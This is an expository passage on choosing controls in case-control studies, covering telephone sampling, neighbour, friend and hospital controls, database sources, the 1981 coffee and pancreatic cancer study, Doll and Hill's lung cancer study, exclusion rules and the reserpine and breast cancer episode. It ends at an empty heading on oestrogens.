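American investigators often had no population register, so they dialled random telephone numbers. Wacholder and colleagues describe the standard method. Investigators took the first eight digits of a ten-digit number from the telephone company's list of working exchanges and added two random digits. If the call reached a home, they made a fixed number of further calls to numbers with the same first eight digits. Otherwise, they discarded that block of 100 numbers.

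This procedure gives every home number the same chance of selection. If a block contains *m* home numbers, the first call keeps the block with probability *m*/100. If the investigators then reach *k* of its homes, each home has a chance of *k*/*m*. The product is *k*/100, which does not depend on *m*. A block with few homes is less likely to be kept, but if it is kept, each of its homes is more likely to be called later.

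The investigators need a random sample of people, but they are sampling telephone numbers. A household with two lines is twice as likely to be called as a household with one. If the investigators accept only one control from each household, a child with a brother or sister of similar age is half as likely to be selected as a child without one. In a study of whether having such a sibling affects a disease, *d*/*c* in the selection formula would be 2, and a true odds ratio of 1 would appear as 2. Deciding separately whether to include each eligible child would remove this error.

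Dialling also misses people without telephones. About 93% of the American population had a telephone, but Wacholder and colleagues report that in 1986 the figure was only 56% for Black people in the South with household incomes below $5,000 a year. The effect on a study depends on how much the exposure differs between homes with and without telephones. Smoking rates differed by one percentage point overall and by four points among households with incomes below $5,000. If 30% of people with telephones and 31% of those without smoked, 93% coverage would change the odds ratio by less than 0.5%. With smoking rates of 30% and 34% and 56% coverage, the odds ratio would be about 9% too high.

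Wacholder and colleagues conclude that households without telephones were often a smaller problem than people who did not answer or refused to take part. Calling replacements for people who refuse does not help, because the sample still contains nobody who refuses. Dialling was also an expensive way to find small groups. Investigators had to screen almost 70 households to find one man aged 75 or older, so some studies used Medicare files for older people. The coverage figures date from a time when a telephone number usually belonged to a household in a known place, so they are now of historical interest.

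### Neighbours and patients of the same practice

Investigators can also recruit controls by visiting houses near the home of each case. This method divides a primary base into small areas and samples the area where each case lived. Neighbours often have similar incomes and access to doctors, so the method can reduce confounding. It also requires neither a register nor a telephone. Investigators must assume that exposure does not affect which neighbour they choose. Interviewers who can pick any house may prefer those where people look likely to cooperate, so Wacholder and colleagues recommend a fixed rule for moving from house to house.

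With a secondary base, a neighbour is a valid control only if they would have gone to the same hospital as the case. If the cases come from a Catholic hospital in a religiously mixed neighbourhood, many neighbours would have gone elsewhere and so fall outside the base. Using them as controls could make any habit that differs between the religious groups appear to cause the disease. Neighbours can also be too similar to the cases. In a study of air pollution, people in the same building would have nearly the same exposure, so comparing them would provide little information.

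A case's family doctor can provide controls who are closer to a secondary base. Investigators who sample from the same practice assume that two of its patients with the same symptoms would follow the same path through the medical system. That assumption can be more plausible for these patients than for neighbours, especially when the cases come from a large city hospital that treats both poor local people and wealthy private patients. The method fails if patients choose the doctor because of a condition related to the exposure. It can also fail if their illnesses have led them to change the habit under study.

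### Friends and relatives

Asking each case to name a friend is inexpensive, and friends often have similar social backgrounds and use medical services in similar ways. Wacholder and colleagues nevertheless have strong reservations about the method. It would be sound if the population consisted of separate circles of friends and the investigators included everyone in the case's circle, because each member would then be a control for any other member who fell ill. But real circles overlap, and friends often would not name each other. Anna may name Beth when Beth would have named someone else. Popular people appear on many lists, while someone whom nobody names cannot be selected as a control despite being able to become a case.

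In one study of childhood diabetes, investigators asked the parents of children with insulin-dependent diabetes to name friends as controls. Compared with these friends, the children with diabetes more often had trouble learning, disliked school and had few friends, and more of them came from families with a recent illness. Some of these differences could reflect real risk factors, or the parents of sick children could have remembered more problems. Wacholder and colleagues think selection is the more likely explanation, because parents may be less likely to name a child who seems to have problems. Some evidence also suggested that parents tended to name children from families with conventional social characteristics.

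Asking for several names and choosing one at random only partly solves the problem, because a child without friends will not be on a longer list either. Friends may still be useful as controls when the exposure is unrelated to friendship, such as the genetic cause of a metabolic disorder. It is much harder to argue that smoking, diet or alcohol use is unrelated to friendship, because friends often share these habits.

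Investigators choose relatives as controls mainly to reduce confounding, not because relatives are a good sample of the base. Siblings share genes and much of their childhood, and spouses share their adult surroundings. Both relationships are mutual, so they avoid the difficulty with friendship circles, but this argument is weaker for cousins and other relatives. A study with sibling controls cannot measure the effect of family size, because each case has a control from the same family.

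The choice of relative can change the result. A study of tonsil removal and Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, used both siblings and spouses as controls and found a higher risk when the controls were spouses. According to Wacholder and colleagues, social class in childhood could have confounded the comparison with spouses and made the risk look too high. Alternatively, social class in adulthood could have confounded the comparison with siblings and made the risk look too low. We cannot tell from the two odds ratios alone which explanation is correct.

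For a sudden event with a short-lived cause, investigators can compare people with themselves. To study whether exertion triggers heart attacks, they can compare the share of attacks that occurred during or soon after exertion with the share of each patient's time that such periods usually took up. Every patient belongs to the study base. Characteristics that stay the same, such as sex and genes, cannot confound the comparison, but something that tends to accompany exertion, such as drinking coffee before exercise, still can.

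### Health records, insurance claims and online data

Investigators today often find both cases and controls in data that someone else collected for another purpose. *Modern sources of controls in case-control studies* (2025), a review in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, extends the 1992 principles to electronic health records, insurance claims, publicly available online data and social media. These sources are much larger than the old registers, but investigators still have to work out who could have appeared in them as a case.

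An insurance database can come close to a primary base, because an insurer knows whom it covers and from what date. Coverage varies greatly between countries. *Development of a Web-Based System for Exploring Cancer Risk* used data from Taiwan's national insurance scheme, which covers more than 99% of the population. The research database contains the claims of two million people chosen at random from the scheme, so controls drawn from it can represent almost all residents of Taiwan.

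American insurance claims often cover a narrower group. *Clinical Features of Patients With Progressive Supranuclear Palsy*, a study of a rare brain disease, used claims from people insured through an employer, their spouses and dependants, and people with insurance that supplements Medicare. People who have no insurance, or only public insurance for people with low incomes, are missing. Membership also changes over time, as Wacholder and colleagues point out for studies that follow a defined group. A woman who loses her job and insurance in May leaves the base then, even if her earlier records remain in the database.

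Health records describe the people who use particular doctors or hospitals. *Risk of ischaemic stroke associated with antiepileptic drugs* used records from 279 primary care centres in Catalonia, which cover 5.8 million people, or 80% of the population. Its study base is fairly clear, since it is the people those centres serve. The base is much less clear in *Metabolic and Laboratory Biomarkers in Early-Onset Versus Late-Onset Colorectal Cancer*, which used the records of 67 American health care organisations. Someone who visits one of their clinics with a broken wrist but would go to another hospital with a suspected cancer is in the database but not in the study base. People who seldom see a doctor may be missing from the database altogether.

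Beesley and Mukherjee warn that an unrepresentative sample of health records can substantially bias estimates of effect. *Illustrating potential effects of alternate control populations on real-world evidence-based statistical analyses* tested different definitions of a control in American insurance claims from more than 75 million people. Minor changes to the control group could lead to significantly different results, and differences remained even when the controls matched the cases in age and sex.

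Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*, object to any use of the design with such data. Sampling controls saves the expense of collecting information about everyone, but a database already contains that information, so investigators can often follow all the exposed and unexposed people in it. This avoids errors in sampling controls from the database, but it still leaves out people the database never covered.

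The base is even harder to define on social media. Suppose investigators find cases among people who post about having a disease and use other members of the platform as controls. The base then consists only of members who would post about the disease if they had it, much as the base for male infertility consists of men who would seek help. If the cases come from a hospital instead, the roster rule applies, and the investigators should keep only the cases who have accounts on the platform. With other online data, they need to find out how people came to be included and whether the cases could have been among them.

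### Controls from outside the base

People outside the study base can be acceptable controls if the exposure is as common among them as it is in the base. The exposure odds in the base and in the control source are then equal in the second form of the selection formula, so the odds ratio is correct. Miettinen described such a group as an "indirect way to probe the base".

Wacholder and colleagues give the example of a study of blood groups in which all the cases are men. Women could not have become cases, but blood groups are equally common in both sexes, so women could serve as controls. The investigators might not even need to recruit them, because published figures could provide the same information. In a study of smoking or occupation, using women as controls could give a badly wrong result. Investigators therefore have to justify the assumption of equal frequency separately for every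 exposure they study, and they often do not know whether it is true.

Dead people are also outside the base, because only the living can develop a disease or die of it. Some investigators have still chosen dead controls for dead cases, so that relatives provide the information about both. This works only if the dead had the same habits as the living population that produced the cases. Wacholder and colleagues cite evidence that habits such as tobacco and alcohol use differed between the two groups, even after researchers excluded deaths from causes they believed were related to those habits. Wacholder and colleagues usually prefer living controls and, where the information has to be comparable, interviews with the controls' relatives, as in Izhevsk.

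Studies based entirely on death records have to use dead controls, so investigators compare people who died of one disease with people who died of other causes, leaving out causes related to the exposure. Death registers are convenient, and their gaps seldom depend much on the cause of death. But the approach may be unsuitable for studying smoking, which contributes to so many causes of death that excluding them all would remove a large share of the possible controls.

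## Hospital controls, and the study of coffee and pancreatic cancer

Hospital patients, like dead controls, are a group selected by illness. They may still be the best available choice for a secondary base, because the hospital at least has a list of the people who came.

### Why investigators recruit other patients

A woman who goes to a hospital with a broken hip might well go there too if she developed the disease under study. Wacholder and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that patients admitted to the same hospital as the cases belong to the same secondary base, though this is harder to assume about the cases' neighbours.

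Patients may also remember their past in similar ways. Someone who has just fallen seriously ill may go over old habits in search of a cause, while a healthy person answering questions at home has less reason to. In one study of testicular cancer, investigators asked the patients' mothers about birth and early childhood. As controls they chose men of the same age with other cancers at the same hospitals, so every mother they interviewed had a son with cancer. The hospitals drew patients from across the United States, and both groups had probably arrived through similar referrals. But Wacholder and colleagues warn that illness alone does not make memories comparable. For example, a man with a broken leg has little reason to wonder whether his diet caused it.

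Hospital controls also cost less to interview, because an interviewer can see several patients in one visit. Patients may be more willing to take part than people at home. Hospital controls are especially convenient when the investigators need blood samples or a physical examination, as in a study of skin cancer that requires a doctor to look for unusual moles.

### The two conditions

For hospital controls to give the right answer, people with the control disease and people with the disease under study must come to the same hospital, and the exposure must be unrelated to the reason for the control's admission.

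Choosing cases and controls from the same hospital does not guarantee that they come from the same population, because one hospital can serve different populations for different diseases. Wacholder and colleagues describe a city teaching hospital that provides ordinary care to poor people nearby and specialist treatment to patients from much further away. If the cases came for specialist treatment and the controls for ordinary care, any habit that differs between poor city residents and other people could appear to affect the disease. Investigators can restrict the study to people who live near the hospital, although this may exclude many cases. They can also compare cases and controls who live at similar distances or who arrived by the same kind of referral.

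The requirement about exposure is usually harder to meet. The exposure may cause or prevent the control disease, patients with that disease may give up the exposure, or, as in Berkson's bias, the exposure may itself affect hospital admission.

The exposure has to be unrelated to the control disease only within the groups that the investigators compare. Suppose a study base is half male, 40% of the men and 20% of the women smoke, and the controls are hernia patients, 90% of whom are men. If smoking is unrelated to hernia within each sex, 38% of the patients will smoke, compared with 30% of the base. Smoking looks related to hernia because men are more likely both to smoke and to have hernias. The difference disappears when the investigators compare men with men and women with women.

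### Choosing the control diseases

If investigators were certain that a disease had no connection with the exposure, they could take all their controls from patients with that disease. Wacholder and colleagues think convincing evidence of this is rare, and recommend drawing controls from more disease groups rather than fewer. This offers some protection if later research links one of the diseases to the exposure.

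Choosing controls with a mix of diseases can greatly reduce bias. Suppose half the people in a base have a harmless exposure, but only a quarter of the patients with one particular disease have it. If all the controls have that disease, the odds ratio will be 3 instead of 1. If only one control in ten has it and the rest match the base, the odds ratio will be 1.1. Mixing diseases helps less when the exposure affects many of them, as smoking does. Because mixing reduces the error without removing it, investigators should still leave out any disease they already know is related to the exposure.

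Investigators can also choose as controls patients whose illness has the same symptoms as the disease under study, so that only test results distinguish them from the cases. Both groups have then reached the hospital by the same route, for what seemed to be the same reason. According to Wacholder and colleagues, Miettinen called such controls "ideal". The controls' illness must still be unrelated to the exposure, and diseases that produce the same symptoms in the same organ may well share some causes.

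### The coffee study of 1981

In *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (March 1981), MacMahon, Yen and colleagues at the Harvard School of Public Health reported a strong association between coffee and pancreatic cancer. They compared 369 patients who had the cancer with 644 control patients. The cases came from 11 hospitals in Boston and Rhode Island, and tissue examination had confirmed each diagnosis.

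According to *coffee and pancreatic cancer*, a set of slides summarising the study, each control was a patient of the same physician in the same hospital as a case. The investigators excluded controls with diseases of the pancreas or diseases associated with smoking or alcohol. They asked participants about tobacco, alcohol, tea and coffee, including how many cups of coffee they drank on a typical day before their current illness began.

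| Coffee per day | Relative risk, adjusted for smoking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | |
| Up to two cups | 1.8 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Three or more cups | 2.7 | 1.6 to 4.7 |

For men and women combined, the risk rose with the amount of coffee they drank, but the pattern differed between the sexes. According to a review by IARC, the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization, the relative risk among women was 1.6 for one or two cups a day, 3.3 for three or four, and 3.1 for five or more. Among men it was 2.6, 2.3 and 2.6 for the same amounts, so men who drank a little coffee appeared to have as much extra risk as men who drank a lot.

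About 20,000 Americans died of pancreatic cancer each year, and the investigators estimated that coffee, if it was a cause, might account for as much as half of all cases. They wrote that others should evaluate the association against further data before taking that possibility seriously. MacMahon nevertheless gave up coffee. In *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, an interview with The Epi Monitor that spring, he said that if he had to choose, he still thought the association more likely to be real than not.

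### The objection to the controls

Much of the criticism concerned the control group. A doctor who treats pancreatic cancer is likely to treat other diseases of the digestive system, so recruiting controls through the cases' doctors brought in many patients with those diseases. IARC gives the following breakdown for 643 of the controls.

| | Cancer | Other disease |
|---|---|---|
| Digestive system | 115 | 117 |
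| Elsewhere in the body | 157 | 254 |

Of these patients, 232 (36%) had digestive disease. People with ulcers or other stomach problems often drink less coffee, because it upsets their stomachs or because a doctor has told them to avoid it. If enough of the controls had cut down, the cases would seem to drink a lot of coffee even if they drank no more than other people in the study base.

An invented example shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose half the people in the study base drink coffee and coffee has no effect on pancreatic cancer. Of 1,000 controls, 400 have a digestive disease, and only a quarter of them drink coffee. Half of the other 600 drink coffee, the same proportion as in the study base.

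| | Drink coffee | Do not drink coffee | Odds of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 400 digestive controls | 100 | 300 | 0.33 |
| 600 other controls | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| All 1,000 controls | 400 | 600 | 0.67 |

Only 40% of the controls drink coffee, so the odds ratio is 1/0.67, or 1.5. Leaving out the digestive patients would bring it back to 1. Wacholder and colleagues point out that the size of the bias depends on how many controls have conditions that change their diet and on how strongly those conditions are related to coffee. If the digestive patients made up 20% of the controls instead of 40%, the odds ratio would be 1.2.

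Some of the digestive patients could have biased the odds ratio in the other direction. If coffee had contributed to their illness, they would have drunk more of it than other people before they fell ill, which would make the odds ratio too low. The critics' explanation holds only if the patients who had given up coffee had a larger effect on the odds ratio than these patients did.

MacMahon conceded part of the objection. He told The Epi Monitor that the relative risks fell when the investigators excluded patients with digestive disorders, but that the association remained, though he did not give the new figures. He also pointed out that the interviewers had asked patients about their coffee drinking before the current illness. This would help with patients whose stomach trouble had started recently, but less with those who had given up coffee during an earlier bout.

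He also argued that the digestive patients might be better controls than the rest, because pancreatic cancer also begins with digestive symptoms and these patients may have resembled the cases more closely. This is similar to the argument for an imitation disease, and it is a good reason to think that both groups would have gone to the same doctors. It does not show that the controls drank as much coffee as people in the study base. The resemblance would correct for changes in diet only if early pancreatic cancer had led the cases to cut down on coffee about as much as the controls had.

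In June the journal printed letters about the study under the paper's own title, *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (1981). One complaint was that the study had left patients with diseases related to smoking and alcohol out of the control group. Smokers tend to drink more coffee, so this would have removed heavy coffee drinkers from the controls and raised the odds ratio further. But comparing people with similar smoking habits should remove most of this error, as it did in the hernia example, provided that smoking explains the link between coffee and the excluded diseases. MacMahon and colleagues adjusted for smoking and found that the association did not change. Excluding smoking-related diseases is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, unless their measure of smoking was poor.

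The correspondence also covered how many patients the investigators had interviewed and then omitted. This group had 2.4 times as many controls as cases, compared with 1.7 times as many in the study itself, so the investigators had omitted a somewhat larger share of the controls. This matters only if coffee drinking affected the chance of omission differently for cases and controls. Many other patients never gave an interview, so their coffee drinking is unknown. IARC reports that the study included 367 of 578 eligible cases and 643 of 1,118 eligible controls, and that controls were most often missed because of illness or early discharge.

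### Later case-control studies

Wynder and colleagues (1983) ran a large study. According to IARC, they compared 275 patients who had pancreatic cancer with 7,994 hospital patients who had diseases unrelated to tobacco. Men who drank at least five cups a day had a relative risk of 1.4 before adjustment for smoking and 1.0 after it. The figure for women was also 1.0. Like MacMahon's controls, theirs did not include patients with smoking-related diseases, so the result supports the view that adjusting for smoking can correct for that exclusion. However, only 45% of potential cases and 35% of potential controls completed an interview in the last year of interviewing.

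MacMahon's group then collected new data in the same area between 1981 and 1984, and the findings did not support the earlier report. Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues (1986), in *Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)*, asked about coffee drinking ten years before diagnosis. According to IARC, the study had 172 cases, and the relative risks for people who drank one to four cups a day were between 1.0 and 1.3. The estimates were clearly higher only for people who drank five or more cups (2.4 for men and 2.2 for women), and these were of borderline statistical significance.

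Most of the association disappeared in the new study, although the controls were again patients of the cases' physicians and many had digestive diseases, including cancer of the colon or stomach, colitis and bowel obstruction. If such controls had produced most of the association in 1981, one might expect them to produce it again, so the result is compatible with chance in the first study. It is also compatible with changes in diet among the first study's controls, because the investigators now asked about coffee drinking ten years earlier. A patient who gave up coffee three years ago because of stomach trouble would still count as a coffee drinker under the new question.

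Studies with two control groups offer a more direct comparison, because both groups are compared with the same cases. IARC describes two examples. Gold and colleagues (1985), in Baltimore, recruited hospital patients without cancer and people reached by random telephone dialling. Norell and colleagues (1986), in Sweden, used patients with inguinal hernia and a sample of the population. The table gives the relative risks for people who drank five or more cups a day. The reference group drank none in the Baltimore study and no more than one cup a day in the Swedish study.

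| | Hospital controls | Population controls |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, men | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Baltimore, women | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Sweden, both sexes | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The Swedish result is what critics of hospital controls would predict, but the Baltimore figures show the opposite. Neither study is large enough to resolve the disagreement. In Sweden the 90% confidence interval was 0.8 to 4.9 with hernia patients and 0.4 to 2.6 with population controls, so the two results could easily differ by chance. The Swedish investigators also collected information differently, by post and telephone for the population controls and by questionnaire at diagnosis for the patients.

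Investigators in Athens made a similar comparison in 1991 and 1992. They matched each of 181 patients with pancreatic cancer to another patient and a hospital visitor, and the same researcher interviewed all three. The patient and visitor controls gave very similar results, and coffee was not associated with the cancer in either comparison. Visitors have no illness that would change their diet, so the agreement suggests that well-chosen hospital controls need not distort estimates of how common coffee drinking is. But visitors are often friends or relatives of patients and may share their habits.

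Some studies that avoided using digestive patients as controls still found an association. In northern Italy, La Vecchia and colleagues (1987) excluded controls with digestive disorders or any condition related to coffee, tobacco or alcohol. Most of their controls had injuries, other orthopaedic problems or conditions that needed general surgery. IARC reports relative risks of 1.7 for one or two cups a day, 1.4 for three or four, and 1.1 for more, after adjustment for smoking and other factors. Among coffee drinkers, the risk fell as consumption rose, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful effect, and only 16 of the cases drank no coffee. Mack and colleagues (1986) used neighbours as controls in Los Angeles and found a relative risk of about 1.6 for five or more cups after adjustment for smoking, but relatives answered for most of the cases.

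### Evidence from cohort studies

A cohort study avoids the problem of choosing controls because investigators ask a large group of people about coffee while they are well and then record who develops cancer. In *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers*, Zhou, Kuan and colleagues (2018) followed 309,797 British women for a median of 13.7 years. None had ever smoked, so smoking could not confound the result. The women developed 962 pancreatic cancers. *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, gives a relative risk of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18) for those who drank five or more cups a day. When Zhou and colleagues combined their data with three other cohorts, the relative risk for two or more cups was 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17).

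Other pooled estimates vary somewhat. *Coffee and cancer risk*, an analysis of 15 cohorts with about 1.2 million people, found a relative risk of 1.02 (0.87 to 1.18) for those who drank the most coffee compared with those who drank the least. Ran, Wang and Sun (2016), in *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk*, pooled 20 cohorts and found 0.75 (0.63 to 0.86), which would mean that heavy coffee drinkers had less cancer. A review from April 2026, *Coffee Consumption and Its Potential Implications for Digestive Tract Carcinogenesis*, describes mostly null findings but mentions one study in which each extra daily cup raised the risk by about 6%. At that rate, three cups a day would raise the risk by about 19%, compared with the 170% increase estimated in 1981.

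### How much of the result the controls explain

If coffee has little or no effect on pancreatic cancer, almost all of the association reported in 1981 was an error. The controls with digestive diseases probably caused some of it, since the relative risks fell when the investigators left them out. Whether they could have caused all of it depends on how unusual their coffee drinking was.

We can roughly estimate how many of the controls with digestive disease would have to have been non-drinkers to explain MacMahon's result. IARC reports that 7% of the controls drank no coffee in another American hospital study from 1981, by Lin and Kessler. Suppose this was also true of MacMahon's study base and of his controls without digestive disease. His group had found relative risks of 2.6 for men and 2.3 for women when comparing all coffee drinkers with non-drinkers. To produce an odds ratio of 2.5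 when coffee had no effect, about 31% of the digestive patients would have to have been non-drinkers. If only the digestive patients without cancer had changed their diets, about 56% of them would have to have been non-drinkers. Even if only 14% of all the digestive patients drank no coffee, twice the share among other people, the odds ratio would be 1.4.

On these assumptions, control selection could easily have added several tenths to the odds ratio, but it could account for the whole association only if the digestive patients were very unusual. MacMahon also stated that an association remained without these patients. Control selection therefore probably explains part of the association, but not all of it. The evidence does not support a more exact figure because the calculation relies on an assumed share of non-drinkers.

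The rest could have come from several sources. Zhou and colleagues suggest that imperfect adjustment for smoking and biased recall of coffee drinking could explain associations in earlier studies. Patients missing from the 1981 study could also have changed the result. Chance may have contributed, particularly since the investigators asked about several habits and coffee was the one that stood out. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the confidence interval for three or more cups began at 1.6.

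### Doll and Hill's hospital controls

Hospital controls had worked much better in the study that helped establish the link between smoking and lung cancer. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who had diseases other than cancer. For each case, the interviewer usually looked for a patient of the same sex and age group in the same hospital at about the same time. If several were suitable, she took the first on the ward list whom the ward sister considered fit for an interview. Among men, 2 of 649 cases and 27 of 649 controls had never been smokers, which gives an odds ratio of about 14.

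About 25% of the cases lived outside London, compared with 14% of the controls, because people with cancer travelled to the city's specialist centres. Doll and Hill therefore made a separate comparison in district hospitals without such centres, where all the patients lived in Greater London. There, 2 of the 98 cases were non-smokers, compared with 9 of the 98 controls, and 21 of the cases smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 11 of the controls. The difference in where people lived could not explain the association anyway, because people outside London smoked less, and having more of them among the cases would have made the association look weaker.

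Doll and Hill also considered whether their controls might have smoked less than other people, which would have raised the odds ratio. They divided all the patients without lung cancer into five disease groups and, after allowing for age and sex, found no significant difference in smoking between the groups. This suggested that no single disease was distorting the controls' smoking rates, but the comparison included only patients, so it could not show whether hospital patients as a whole smoked more or less than the study base.

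Later research gave more reason to suspect that smoking was more common among the controls than in the study base. Smoking causes heart disease, chronic bronchitis and many other illnesses, so a mixed group of hospital patients is likely to contain too many smokers, like the cardiovascular patients in the earlier example. If 6% of the men in the study base had never smoked, instead of the 4.2% among Doll and Hill's controls, the correct odds ratio would have been about 21. Such an excess of smokers among the controls can hide some of the danger of smoking, but it cannot create a false link with lung cancer. The controls in the coffee study might instead have avoided coffee, which can make a harmless habit look dangerous.

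Doll and Hill's data include a group close to Miettinen's ideal. The interviewers had questioned 209 patients who they believed had lung cancer but who turned out not to have it. Doll and Hill used these patients to check whether the interviewers had exaggerated the smoking of anyone they thought had the disease. The patients are also useful as controls, because most had been admitted to one hospital for an examination of the airways and many had presumably come with similar symptoms. Based on the two groups combined, about 37 of the 209 would have smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day if they had smoked as much as the lung cancer patients of the same age and sex, but only 16 did. Some of these patients probably had chest diseases caused by smoking, which would have made the difference too small.

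## Deciding whom to exclude from the control group

Critics of the coffee study objected that its control group included patients with digestive diseases and excluded those with smoking-related diseases. Excluding people can improve a control group or spoil it, depending on why investigators exclude them and whether the same rule applies to the cases.

### One rule for both groups

An exclusion must apply equally to cases and controls, and Wacholder and colleagues list several good reasons to exclude people. Investigators may leave out people who do not speak the language of the interview, because their answers would be less accurate. In a study of oral contraceptives and breast cancer, they can leave out women who were past childbearing age when the pill came into common use, since hardly any of them took it. In a study of leukaemia, they can leave out people who had chemotherapy for Hodgkin's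 disease, because the treatment probably caused most of the leukaemia in that group. Investigators then cannot tell from the study whether the exposure has a different effect in the people they left out.

Kopec and Esdaile (1990), in *Bias in case-control studies*, compare the design with a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance. A trial can admit only volunteers, or only the patients on one ward, and still compare the treatments correctly, because eligibility is decided before assignment. Later exclusions can distort the result, since they may remove different people from each treatment group. A case-control study has no assignment, but its investigators can approximate exclusion before assignment by basing exclusions on what people were like before the disease began and applying them in the same way to cases and controls.

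An exclusion rule can apply to both cases and controls but remove only controls. In a study of cancer of the womb, investigators leave out women who had already had a hysterectomy, an operation that removes the womb. None of the cases can have had one before diagnosis, so the rule removes only controls. The excluded women were not at risk of the disease, so they were never in the study base. If they took hormones more often than other women, keeping them as controls would make the odds ratio for hormones too low.

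Investigators do not need to exclude controls who had little opportunity to be exposed. In an example from Wacholder and colleagues, a study examines whether a cancer treatment causes leukaemia, and the control for a treated case may be a patient whose doctor never prescribes that treatment. Such patients are part of the study base and make the treatment less common in it. Excluding them from the controls but not from the cases would make the treatment look too common among the controls and its effect too small.

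### Present illness and past history

Excluding control diseases linked to the exposure appears to break this rule, because investigators keep cases who have those diseases. Wacholder and colleagues resolve the conflict with a distinction for which they cite Lubin and Hartge's *Excluding controls* (1984). Investigators should exclude potential controls whose current hospital admission is for a disease linked to the exposure. They should not exclude someone merely for having had such a disease in the past, unless they also exclude cases with the same history.

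Investigators find hospital controls through their reason for admission. If they stop recruiting from the heart ward, they give up one way of sampling the base, but people with heart disease can still enter the study through other wards. Medical history, however, is a characteristic of everyone in the base, including the cases.

In an invented example, a heart drug has no effect on a certain cancer. In the study base, 20% of women have heart disease, a quarter of those women take the drug, and nobody else does, so users make up 5% of the base and 40 of the 800 cases. The same hospital that supplied the cases has 1,600 possible controls. Of these, 400 came to the hospital for heart disease, and 100 of them take the drug. The other 1,200 came for unrelated reasons and resemble the base, so 240 have a history of heart disease and 60 take the drug.

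| Controls used | Take the drug | Do not take it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,600 patients | 160 | 1,440 | 0.47 |
| The 1,200 not admitted for heart disease | 60 | 1,140 | 1.0 |
| The same, without three quarters of those with a history of heart disease | 15 | 1,005 | 3.5 |

If all the patients serve as controls, the drug appears to protect against the cancer, because the control group contains too many heart patients. Excluding the women admitted for heart disease gives the right answer. But if the investigators also exclude 180 of the 240 women with a history of heart disease, a harmless drug appears to multiply the odds of cancer by 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 6.4). This happens because women with heart disease now make up 6% of the controls but 20% of the cases.

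The investigators could repair this by also removing three quarters of the cases who have heart disease. That would leave 10 drug users among 680 cases, the same proportion as among the controls. Or they could keep all the cases and compare those with heart disease only with controls who have it, since a quarter of the women with heart disease take the drug in both groups. This second repair requires some controls with heart disease. If the investigators had removed all 240 of them, no control would take the drug, and they could not estimate its effect.

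The bias from an exclusion depends on how many exposed people it removes. In the example, removing a quarter of the women with a history of heart disease would give an odds ratio of 1.3, and removing half would give 1.8. Lubin calculated, for several sets of cancer mortality data, that the bias was quite small when investigators left out controls who developed other diseases possibly related to the exposure. The bias is much larger for the invented drug because all its users have the disease that the investigators exclude. Many real drugs are like this, since doctors prescribe them for one condition.

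### Reserpine and breast cancer

In September 1974, three studies in a single issue of the *Lancet* linked breast cancer with reserpine, a well-established treatment for high blood pressure that comes from *Rauwolfia* plants. The studies, one of them co-written by Richard Doll, suggested that women who took reserpine might have three to four times the risk of other women. An editorial, *Rauwolfia and breast cancer* (1974), followed within a month. The link was biologically plausible. According to *Reserpine the maligned antihypertensive* (1985), the drug strongly stimulates prolactin, a hormone that acts on the breast, and researchers had similar worries about antipsychotic drugs.

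Nine studies published between 1975 and 1980 contradicted the three reports. One, *Rauwolfia derivatives and breast cancer* (1975), compared women in Olmsted County, Minnesota, who had breast cancer with women of the same age who had gallstones. The two groups differed in their history of high blood pressure, but among women with high blood pressure, cases and controls used rauwolfia drugs at the same rate. Comparing only these women is the second repair in the invented example, and it works even if one group contains too few of them.

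*Matched-pairs study of reserpine use and breast cancer* (Laska, Siegel and colleagues, 1975) used psychiatric patients instead. The researchers matched 55 women with breast cancer to other patients of the same age, year of admission, psychiatric diagnosis, race and religion. They found no significant increase in risk however they defined reserpine use, although a study of only 55 pairs could miss a small increase.

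In an affluent retirement community, investigators drew their controls from a roster of all the women who lived there, regardless of illness. One in five of these controls had a record of rauwolfia use, and the risk ratio was 1.2 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). Ratios for other drugs and for measures of medical care use were also between 1.0 and 2.0. The slight excess among reserpine users may therefore have had more to do with seeing doctors often than with reserpine.

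A review of all these studies judged the original association to be wrong but did not identify its cause. Horwitz and Feinstein proposed one in *Exclusion bias and the false relationship of reserpine and breast cancer* (1985). The original case-control study had excluded patients with cardiovascular disease from its control group. Since doctors prescribed reserpine for high blood pressure, this would have removed many of the women most likely to take it, while similar women remained among the cases. Horwitz and Feinstein argued from their own research that the exclusion might have produced the false association.

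The explanation depends on which women with cardiovascular disease the investigators excluded. Excluding women hospitalized for that disease would have been correct under Lubin and Hartge's rule. The bias arises only if the investigators also excluded women admitted for something else who also had heart disease or high blood pressure. With the proportions in the invented example, they would have had to exclude about 70% of these women to make a harmless drug appear to triple the odds. That is possible if they searched each patient's history carefully, but excluding fewer would explain only part of the result. The argument concerns the original study, so it accounts for the other two reports only if their investigators chose controls in a similar way.

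By 1987 IARC had 16 case-control and three cohort studies to consider. Their estimates of relative risk ranged from 0.6 to over 3, and the studies with the best methods showed little or no increase. IARC classed the human evidence as inadequate, partly because of a large study of women who attended breast screening. In that study, the odds ratio was 1.2 (0.9 to 1.8) for any use of rauwolfia drugs, but 4.5 (2.3 to 11.6) for use over ten years or more.

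An excess of that size is hard to explain through prolactin. IARC cites a comparison in which women who had taken reserpine for at least five years had prolactin levels about 50% higher than other women, which the researchers expected to raise the risk of breast cancer only slightly. The result for long-term users could be a chance finding in a small subgroup, but the studies that found no overall effect do not rule out a risk confined to them. The original claim of a large risk for users in general has little support.

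### Oestrogens and endometrial cancer

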